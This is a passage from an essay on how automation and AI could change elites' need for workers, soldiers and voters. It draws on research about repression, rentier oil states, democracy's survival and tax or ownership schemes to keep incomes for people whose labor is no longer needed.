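Huber and Mayoral (2015) point out in *Inequality, Ethnicity and Civil Conflict* that earlier research found no robust link between economic inequality and civil conflict. But they found more conflict where inequality within ethnic groups was high. This fits the idea that a rebellion needs both money and fighters, since a group with rich and poor members can supply both.

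### Repression has needed people

A landlord needs guards to put down a revolt, but the guards could overthrow the landlord themselves. Suppose machines produce the 2,000 sacks and 20 of the tenants are guards. If the guards got rid of the landlord and left the other 79 tenants at subsistence, each guard would have about 60 sacks. The landlord must therefore pay the guards enough, or keep them divided enough, that they don't try.

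Guimaraes (2016) models a government in which nobody can rule without the army, so the army is the elite. This "incumbent army" sets the rules to benefit its own members, but the threat of rebellion limits what it can take from everyone else.

In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) try to measure how much work goes into keeping order. They count police, private guards, soldiers, prison and court staff, and supervisors, who make sure employees work. They also count prisoners and the unemployed, because the fear of prison or of losing a job helps keep people in line.

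Bowles and Jayadev had to leave police and private guards out of their comparisons between countries. Even so, guard labor ranged from about a tenth of the labor force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in the United States and Britain. Among the advanced economies they compared, its share correlated with income inequality at 0.91, though they warn that this doesn't establish a cause. In a later article quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, they wrote that the American share had risen fivefold since 1890.

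The correlation is weaker evidence about revolt than it seems, because it comes almost entirely from supervisors. American military employment fell from 5.4% of the labor force in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002. An elite that employed nobody would need no supervisors, so the total cost of controlling people could fall even if the risk of revolt rose.

Guards can also refuse orders. On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar of the time, soldiers in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting food shortages and the war. The next morning, a unit that had taken part in the shooting killed its commander and called on neighboring regiments to join it. By evening, tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days.

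In the Philippines in February 1986, the defense minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces turned against President Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. Huge crowds gathered to protect the rebels' camps. Tank crews would not drive through the crowds, and helicopter crews sent against the rebels landed and joined them. Marcos fled three days after the rebellion began.

Disobedience in the army threatens a ruler only if it spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. His superiors replaced him, other officers led the troops in, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison.

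### What automation would change

*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on democracy and AI, argues that automation could make repression cheaper. Surveillance could help stop a revolt before it starts, and automated weapons could reduce the need for soldiers. In the formula, both would lower the chance that revolt succeeds. Machines also don't mutiny out of sympathy with a crowd or demand a share of the harvest. Their makers could design them to refuse some orders, but an elite choosing its own guards would have little reason to buy such machines.

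Machines took over some guard labor long before modern AI. Bowles and Jayadev describe how American trucking companies in the 1980s installed trip recorders that logged a truck's speed and idle time. Because companies could now check how their own drivers behaved, those drivers slowed down, and drivers who owned their trucks lost much of their advantage.

The best evidence on governments comes from China. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that Chinese county governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods after they installed digital surveillance systems. Xu's explanation is that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep everybody reasonably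 content, while one that can needs to deal only with those few.

Xu's result is especially relevant to extraction because it suggests that surveillance can replace sharing as well as prevent protest. But it does not show that governments can do without police. Public security spending rose in the counties Xu studied, and police officers still made the arrests. So far, surveillance has mostly made human police more effective.

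Small concessions may become rarer too. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in another paper that protesters may read a modest concession as weakness and demand more, so an elite may have to choose between repression and giving up power altogether. If so, cheaper repression could lead the elite to choose repression even when a compromise would have suited both sides.

New weapons could also help rebels. Von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups other than governments within two decades. But ordinary weapons have been a poor substitute for organization or allies. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they still needed NATO air power to help them overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Defenders of armed deterrence reply that citizens don't have to be able to win, as long as suppressing them wouldn't be worth it. Cheap automated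 force would weaken that argument too.

Automation could raise or lower d, the fraction of income that a revolt destroys. If the machines kept running under new owners, rebels would inherit a working economy without having to rebuild a workforce. With d at 10% and an even chance of success, the elite could take at most 55% of income. But if the owners could lock the machines so that nobody else could use them, d would be close to 100% and the rebels would win almost nothing. The elite's maximum would also be close to 100%, even if revolt were certain to succeed.

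### Milanovic's four classes

Milanovic's essay sketching a society with a large surplus population is partly about this problem. He puts two classes between the surplus population at the bottom and the extraordinarily rich owners at the top, whom he calls techno-lords. One is made up of service workers whom AI can't yet replace. The other is made up of people who combine high salaries with high income from capital, as about 3% of Americans do now.

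Milanovic expects the elite to try to keep the bottom class quiet with "bread and circuses", as Roman rulers did. The modern version would be a minimum benefit for life and cheap streaming entertainment at all hours. He doubts that this would work, because people with nothing to do would have plenty of time to plot rebellions, and having enough money to survive would not make them happy.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that unrest is more likely when people give up little by taking part, as in a recession. People without jobs can't lose them by joining a protest, but those who live on government benefits can lose the benefits, and surveillance would make it easier to decide whose payments to stop. Dependence on the state might therefore discourage revolt more than unemployment encourages it.

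AI could also ruin some of the rich. Milanovic points out that new technology would destroy the value of much existing capital, so former capitalists might join the discontented. They could bring money, connections and experience running organizations, which the people at the bottom mostly lack.

He thinks such a society would be more politically turbulent than poorer countries with less AI, because it would have no real middle class to stabilize it. That prediction assumes discontented people can act on their discontent, which repression may prevent. North Korea, for example, has been poor and repressive but stable for decades.

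### When the rich fight one another

Milanovic does not expect the techno-lords to act together. An ambitious one might lead the discontented against the others. He mentions the fall of the Roman Republic, when rival nobles fought for power, and the struggles between oligarchs in Russia after communism.

Insiders have been much more dangerous to dictators than popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. An elite of thousands would probably have trouble staying united, especially if a few of its members controlled the best AI.

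But rivalry helps ordinary people only if the rivals need them. The Philippine rebels needed crowds to stand between them and the tanks. Suppose two landlords in the valley are fighting with machines, and 80 armed tenants would add as much to either side as five more machines. At 50 sacks a year each, the five machines would cost 250 sacks, while feeding the 80 tenants would take 800, so both landlords would buy machines. Ordinary people would have more to offer in a contest decided by legitimacy or votes, or if neither side could get more machines in time.

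Conflict between elites can also hurt the people they recruit. Roman generals promised their soldiers land and often delivered it, but they got some of it by evicting Italian farmers. The republic's poor did not gain lasting power from the civil wars, which ended with rule by one man.

### Operators, strikes and sabotage

An automated security force would still need people for some time to maintain it, update its software and supply its chips and electricity. Each of these people might have more power than an ordinary guard, because one refusal could stop the whole system. But an elite can pay a handful of people lavishly and watch them closely.

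Whether refusals can stop an attack depends largely on how many operators have to cooperate. Suppose the landlord's machines have two operators, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order to attack the tenants. If the machines need both operators, the chance that the attack fails is almost 10%. If either operator can run them alone, it is 0.25%. Full automation would remove the operators, leaving only the people whose orders the machines follow.

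Strikes can defeat even an elite that controls the army. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin, and the army's leaders refused to fight them. The elected government fled and supported a general strike. Millions of workers stopped work, many civil servants refused to cooperate with the new rulers, and the coup collapsed within a week.

A strike has this power only because other people need the work done. If the tenants refuse to plant, the landlord loses the whole harvest in the labor valley but nothing in the machine valley. If 20 tenants operate the machines, those 20 could still strike on everyone's behalf, as skilled workers have sometimes won gains for less skilled ones. But the landlord could also offer them a better deal than the other 79 get.

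People whose work is worthless can still do damage. If machines harvest 200,000 sacks a year and desperate tenants could destroy 1% of that, the landlord could lose 2,000 sacks a year. Feeding all 99 tenants takes 990, so even a purely selfish landlord would rather feed them. If the harvest were only 2,000 sacks, the tenants would have to threaten almost half of it to make feeding them worthwhile. Sabotage therefore becomes a more effective threat as the economy grows, provided that the damage people can do grows with it.

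But the landlord could guard the machines instead of feeding the tenants, which would take less grain if protection required 500 sacks a year. Driving the tenants out of the valley might take even less, if the landlord could do it without a fight. The threat of revolt also protects the tenants only up to the damage they could do, so it might secure them 10 sacks each but no share of the other 199,000.

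## Votes, law and transfers as a limit

The threat of sabotage might win the valley's tenants 10 sacks each, but a vote could win them much more. If the valley set its taxes by majority vote, 99 tenants could outvote one landlord and take most of the harvest without a fight. They would get it only if the landlord, or whoever commands the police, accepted the result.

### Why elites accepted democracy

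Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites accepted democracy when refusing it became worse for them than conceding it. Rich landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide up an estate and farm the pieces. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as tax-funded schools that produced better workers.

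Refusing workers' demands became riskier over the same period. Workers lived close together in cities, where they could organize, and governments needed them as soldiers. A railroad strike could stop production in other industries.

Full automation would reverse most of these changes. Owners who employ nobody would not benefit from schools or be hurt by strikes. If machines also do the policing and fighting, crowds and reluctant conscripts would have less leverage. But voters would probably ask for larger transfers, because people without wages would depend on them. Voters could also redistribute an automated company's stock without disrupting its machines, and they might doubt that its owners had earned their wealth.

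The landlord's choice might look like this, with made-up numbers.

| | Workers needed | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax that voters would impose | 400 sacks | 990 sacks |
| Landlord's gain from better-educated workers | 150 sacks | 0 |
| Net cost of accepting the vote | 250 sacks | 990 sacks |
| Expected cost of refusing it (strikes, unrest, repression) | 300 sacks | 50 sacks |

The landlord accepts the vote in the first case and refuses it in the second. The tenants demand little in the second case, since 990 sacks would only keep them alive.

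Historians and political scientists disagree about which of these pressures mattered. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main one and notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments needed willing soldiers. Schooling is a weaker explanation than it seems, because its benefits took decades to arrive and went to employers in general, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for it.

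Machines could replace soldiers as well as skilled workers, so it hardly matters for the effect of automation which explanation is right, unless elites conceded the vote for reasons unrelated to needing people. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, after almost a quarter of its adult European women had signed a petition, and neither war nor a threat of revolution easily explains that.

### Would established democracies last?

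The table describes an elite deciding whether to grant the vote. In a country that already holds elections, the elite would have to take the vote away, which requires help from officials, judges and police. Voters could also act before the owners of AI became strong enough to try.

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects something like this in rich countries. In his account, democracy lasts as long as the losers of an election would rather accept defeat than overthrow the system. The rich are more willing to accept defeat when average incomes are high, because they miss the tax money less, and when they can move their assets abroad. High inequality makes them less willing, because voters then demand more from them. AI would probably raise average incomes, asset mobility and inequality in rich countries, so its effects on democracy would partly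 cancel out.

Elections can also correct the problem, a process Boix calls "re-equilibration". Voters will remove politicians who ignore millions of people losing their jobs. To stay in office, politicians might pay for retraining, raise transfers or restrict the technology.

The historical record seems reassuring. Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries where average income was below $2,500, and a third where it was between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened where it was above $10,000.

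But the data end in 2007. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although its average income was well above $10,000. A more basic problem is that the rich democracies in the data became rich by employing most of their people, so the data can't show whether high income or the need for workers protected democracy.

Boix also worries that money could stop elections from working as a correction. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as labor unions in the 1980s and four times as much as unions by 2012. Companies that hire few people might lobby against paying for public schools. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which could lose their factories to automated ones in rich countries and have less money to compensate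 anyone.

Institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain's House of Lords, which landowners dominated, could still veto laws in 1909, decades after industry had overtaken farming. That year it rejected a budget that taxed land and helped pay for old-age pensions, and in 1911 it lost its veto. Democracy could likewise survive long after its economic basis has gone, then lose its power in a fight over redistribution. Von Knebel cites a finding that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a complete breakdown.

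### States that live on oil

Rentier states already need little tax or work from their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue. They are the closest real test of what happens when a government can fund itself without a productive population.

The table compares three of them. The figures are approximate, and oil production is for 2024.

| | Norway | Kuwait | Chad |
|---|---|---|---|
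| Share of government revenue from oil and gas | 30% | 90% | About half |
| Crude oil produced per citizen | More than 100 barrels a year | 600 barrels a year | Fewer than 3 barrels a year |
| What citizens receive | Free health care and schooling, and public pensions | Free health care and schooling, cheap electricity, and government jobs for most working citizens | Very little; about one child in ten dies before the age of five |
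| Political rights | Free elections | The emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024 | One president ruled from 1990 to 2021, and his son took over |
| Foreign workers | The same labor laws as citizens, and a vote in local elections after three years | About two-thirds of the population; no vote, and a legal minimum wage of about $200 a month for domestic workers | Few; many Chadians go abroad to work |

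Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) puts its sovereign wealth fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person. Norway's usual rule is to spend about 3% of the fund a year, which provides roughly $9,000 a person. Norwegians still pay high taxes and most adults work, so while Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, it doesn't show that one can survive without workers.

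Kuwait is a better test of that. Its private economy relies on foreign workers, who receive little, while citizens, whose labor it could more easily do without, receive generous support. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and more than a year of free staple food, but excluded foreigners.

Usefulness alone doesn't give people a share of the surplus. Employers in Kuwait can replace a foreign worker with another from a poorer country, and many foreign workers risk losing their right to stay if they leave their employer. Citizens have a legal claim to a share that doesn't depend on their work, but the ruler largely decides who is a citizen. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become citizens through marriage.

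Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt led oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states. Their clearest case is Oman, which in 1970 had three modern schools and faced a Communist-led rebellion in the south. That year the sultan's son overthrew his father and began spending oil money on schools, roads and hospitals while fighting the rebels.

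Chad could not have matched this spending. At $70 a barrel, sharing out all its oil equally would give each person about $200 a year. But its government also broke a legal promise to spend the money on the poor. In return for the World Bank's support for an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved a tenth of its direct oil revenue for future generations and most of the rest for priorities such as health and education. Oil began to flow in 2003, and by early 2006 the government had abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended its loans, then compromised, and in 2008 it withdrew. It had much less leverage once Chad had its own oil money.

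### Does oil cause autocracy?

Comparing three countries can't show how oil affects politics, and researchers disagree about the effect. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. In a 2012 book, he reported that oil states were about 50% more likely than others to be autocracies.

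Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons do not separate the effect of oil from the other differences between countries such as Kuwait and Denmark. Kuwait had a ruling family before it had oil, and might be an autocracy today even without oil. They followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter.

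In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so oil did less to reduce rulers' dependence on their citizens. An average over two centuries would hide this change.

This reply is persuasive because it explains both sets of findings. But it relies on a few decades in which many countries without oil became democratic, partly because the Cold War ended. The evidence is stronger that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power than that it destroys democracies. Consistent with this, a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

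### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine fear that AI could affect every country the way oil has affected some. Once AI replaces workers, governments would get most of their revenue from AI companies and their business customers. Spending on schools, health and infrastructure for ordinary people would no longer bring in tax revenue. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind countries that let the companies reinvest the money.

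They apply this to jobs that people might want humans to keep. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but that won't save teachers' jobs if the government has no reason to pay for schools.

Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to provide a similar share in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun. For comparison, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

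Norway's position on this scale shows that the measure captures a government's temptation to neglect people but not whether it gives in. The argument also assumes that governments spend money only for a financial return, but elected politicians spend money on retired people because retired people vote. The curse therefore has to weaken elections before it can reliably cut off support. Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable, and they want to strengthen democratic institutions and keep people economically relevant.

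*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes how citizens could lose influence over government even while elections continue. Governments need people to serve as police and soldiers, pay taxes, and write and apply the law. Each role gives people some influence. A judge, for example, can interpret a law leniently. As AI takes over these roles, politicians might rely on it to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens could still vote, but they might no longer understand the laws or be able to change how the government works. Governments that kept people in charge could fall behind rival states that didn't.

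Redistribution could make this worse. If people stop paying taxes and start living on government payments, they lose a source of influence over the government, and their dependence gives it influence over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a shifted burden, because solving the economic problem creates a political one. This is a serious objection to any plan in which one central office pays everyone's income. But without the payments, people would still lack influence and would also have no food.

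This scenario assumes that AI keeps improving while the institutions around it decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. The assumption is open to doubt, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, which work badly in countries with failing governments. But the scenario doesn't require every institution to decay, since a state could maintain its power grid and still ignore its citizens.

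### Where the comparison with oil fails

Oil states sell to countries full of workers and depend on those countries for technology and often for military protection. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no such countries would be left. Many Chadians now emigrate to find work, but people in a badly governed state would no longer have that option.

Rulers of oil-rich states also have some reason to invest in their people, because demand for oil may fall. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries and has brought many more women into the workforce. Drago and Laine point out that governments would have less reason to diversify away from AI, because it does not run out as an oil field does.

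Even Kuwait needs foreign workers, officials and soldiers. Oil states therefore show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' labor, but they don't show what would happen if it needed no human labor.

Other differences are more encouraging. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which was a democracy long before it had AI, whereas many oil exporters were autocracies when they began earning oil money. AI could also produce far more income than oil, and in far more countries. Chad's oil, for example, could not have supported its population even under a generous government.

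Who receives the income first also matters. Oil freed governments from depending on their citizens most clearly when the governments owned the oil. If private companies own the AI, the government still has to tax them, so it might come to depend on the companies instead of becoming independent. Unlike oil fields, companies can move, so they could threaten to leave. But data centers and power stations are hard to move once built, so the threat applies mostly to future investment.

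### Turning subsistence into a legal right

A law could replace the economic reason for leaving people enough to live on. Suppose the government pays everyone a fixed income of s, the subsistence minimum, out of taxes on the elite. The most a tiny elite can keep is then 1 − s / average income, the same as the old maximum elite share. If the payment is instead a fraction b of average income, the maximum becomes:

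maximum elite share = 1 − b

With a harvest of 200,000 sacks and 100 people, a fixed subsistence payment of 10 sacks each leaves the landlord with about 99.5% of the harvest. A payment of 20% of average income gives each person 400 sacks and limits the landlord to about 80% of the harvest, however large it grows. Linking the payment to average income therefore limits inequality in a way that a subsistence payment doesn't.

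In Jackson and Kanik's model of partial automation, the tax on the winners depends on whether displaced workers are guaranteed their old level of consumption or a constant share of income. The tax needed to maintain their consumption rises at first, then falls as the economy grows. The tax rate needed to maintain their share keeps rising.

Even a modest promise can fail if the payment doesn't keep up with prices. In 2010 Iran, an oil-rich autocracy, cut fuel and bread subsidies and began paying almost everyone about $45 a month, more than a quarter of the median household's income. The government left the payment unchanged for years, and inflation wiped out most of its value.

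Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. The Marshall Islands comes close. In late 2025 it began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped finance.

### What could the government tax?

Most governments now rely heavily on taxing work, which stops being enough when work earns little. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labor tax can raise as a share of national income:

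maximum revenue = labor share / (1 + ε × labor share)

ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor receives two-thirds of income, the tax can raise at most 50% of national income. If labor's share falls to 10%, the maximum falls to 9.5%.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace labor taxes mainly with taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a one-time levy on existing wealth, because owners pay it whenever they spend. It doesn't discourage them from investing. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

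A consumption tax stops working if owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, reinvest almost everything. Raising 990 sacks for the valley's tenants would require a tax of almost 200% if the landlord consumed 500 sacks and invested the rest, and almost 2,000% if the landlord consumed only 50. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital each year. With faster growth and different assumptions about how people value the future, it takes about 11%.

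A 4% tax would cover the tenants' subsistence once the capital was worth about 25,000 sacks. But in the model, an AI system that owns all the capital simply pays whatever the government demands. It doesn't lobby, hide its assets or threaten anyone. The model can show how much to tax a powerful owner, but not how to make that owner pay. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the paper.)

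Growiec and colleagues compare a wider range of policies under partial and full automation. They assume the government shares out the revenue from each tax as a basic income. The last column of the table is not from their paper.

| Policy | Long-run effect on income inequality, partial automation | Long-run effect, full automation | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving everyone an equal stake in capital | Lower | Lower | Courts that protect small owners |
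| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Lower | Lower | Tax collectors who can find the assets and stop owners moving them |
| Selling permits to build computers and robots | Lower | Lower | Inspectors who can find unlicensed machines |
| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower | Land registries and electricity meters |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower | Owners who keep buying things for themselves |
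| Tax on AI software or its output | No lasting change | No lasting change | AI software that still earns a large share of income |

A tax on AI software would raise little money if, as Growiec and colleagues expect, almost all income goes to the owners of computers and robots rather than the owners of software. A tax on each word or image that an AI produces might raise a lot at first but very little later.

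But they rank the policies by their effect on inequality, not by whether everyone stays alive. If AI software earned just 1% of a harvest of 200,000 sacks, a 50% tax on it would raise 1,000 sacks, enough to feed all 99 tenants. So a tax that barely reduces inequality can still prevent starvation, at least until software's share falls further.

Owners cannot avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, an advantage that matters more as they become more powerful. Land and other natural resources now earn less than 5% of income, so a land tax could not yet replace most other taxes. It could raise much more if machines made land scarce, which is when people without land would most need the money.

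Permits would let governments act before anyone builds the machines. *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project that Growiec and colleagues discuss, would have countries agree to limit how many robots and computers they produce, auction the permits and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". A government can refuse a permit more easily than it can tax a company that already controls much of the economy. But the limit would need international agreement, because a country that ignored it could build more machines than its rivals.

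### Owning a share

With a tax, the government has to take money from powerful owners every year. If people already own part of the machines, the government only has to protect what they have. Boix suggests giving everyone some capital at birth and letting them spend the returns but not the capital itself.

Russia shows why that restriction matters. In 1992 its government began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that stakes will reduce inequality only if people can't sell or accumulate them.

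The United States has adopted a very small version of this idea. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday and then earn about $120 a year, which is far too little to live on. The owner can also eventually withdraw the balance.

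A public fund avoids the problem of people selling their shares, and it can pay for a generous state, but it doesn't make the state that controls it answer to citizens. Norway and Kuwait both have enormous funds. Norwegians can vote out a government that misuses theirs, while Kuwait has had no parliament to oversee its fund since 2024.

Even in a democracy, the law may protect a public fund's capital better than it protects the people who live on the fund's payments. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save part of its oil revenue in a fund. The state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, but the constitution protects only the fund's capital. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that legislators decide each year how much to pay.

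### Who would enforce the law?

Governments can tax the rich today because officials, judges and police carry out the law, and because voters can punish politicians who don't. Most of these officials are not rich. If AI did their jobs, enforcement would depend on whoever could change the AI's instructions. A government could build systems that kept making transfer payments even when a president ordered them to stop, and such systems might be harder to bribe than people. But this protection would disappear if the president could replace the software. Requiring courts, legislators and an independent agency to approve any change would make replacing it harder, as long as one person didn't control all three.

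A government can introduce a consumption tax late if it still answers to voters, especially where it already has a sales tax. Public funds and individual stakes in AI companies benefit more from an early start, because shares cost less before these companies take over much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood list both among the steps to take before labor loses its importance. The shares also work as insurance, since they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it replaces most workers.

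Governments have rarely acted so early. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and the value-added tax as responses, sometimes made "belatedly", to major economic changes. Late reform was possible in those cases partly because workers could still strike and vote. It might not be possible once people have lost their bargaining power.

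Some AI companies say they would accept higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote a 2026 proposal from OpenAI to rely more on taxing capital, and a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the solution will involve "taxes on people like me". These statements cost the companies nothing until a legislature acts, and they don't bind future owners. But they make it harder for the companies to oppose such taxes now, while the companies still need workers and voters can still impose the taxes.
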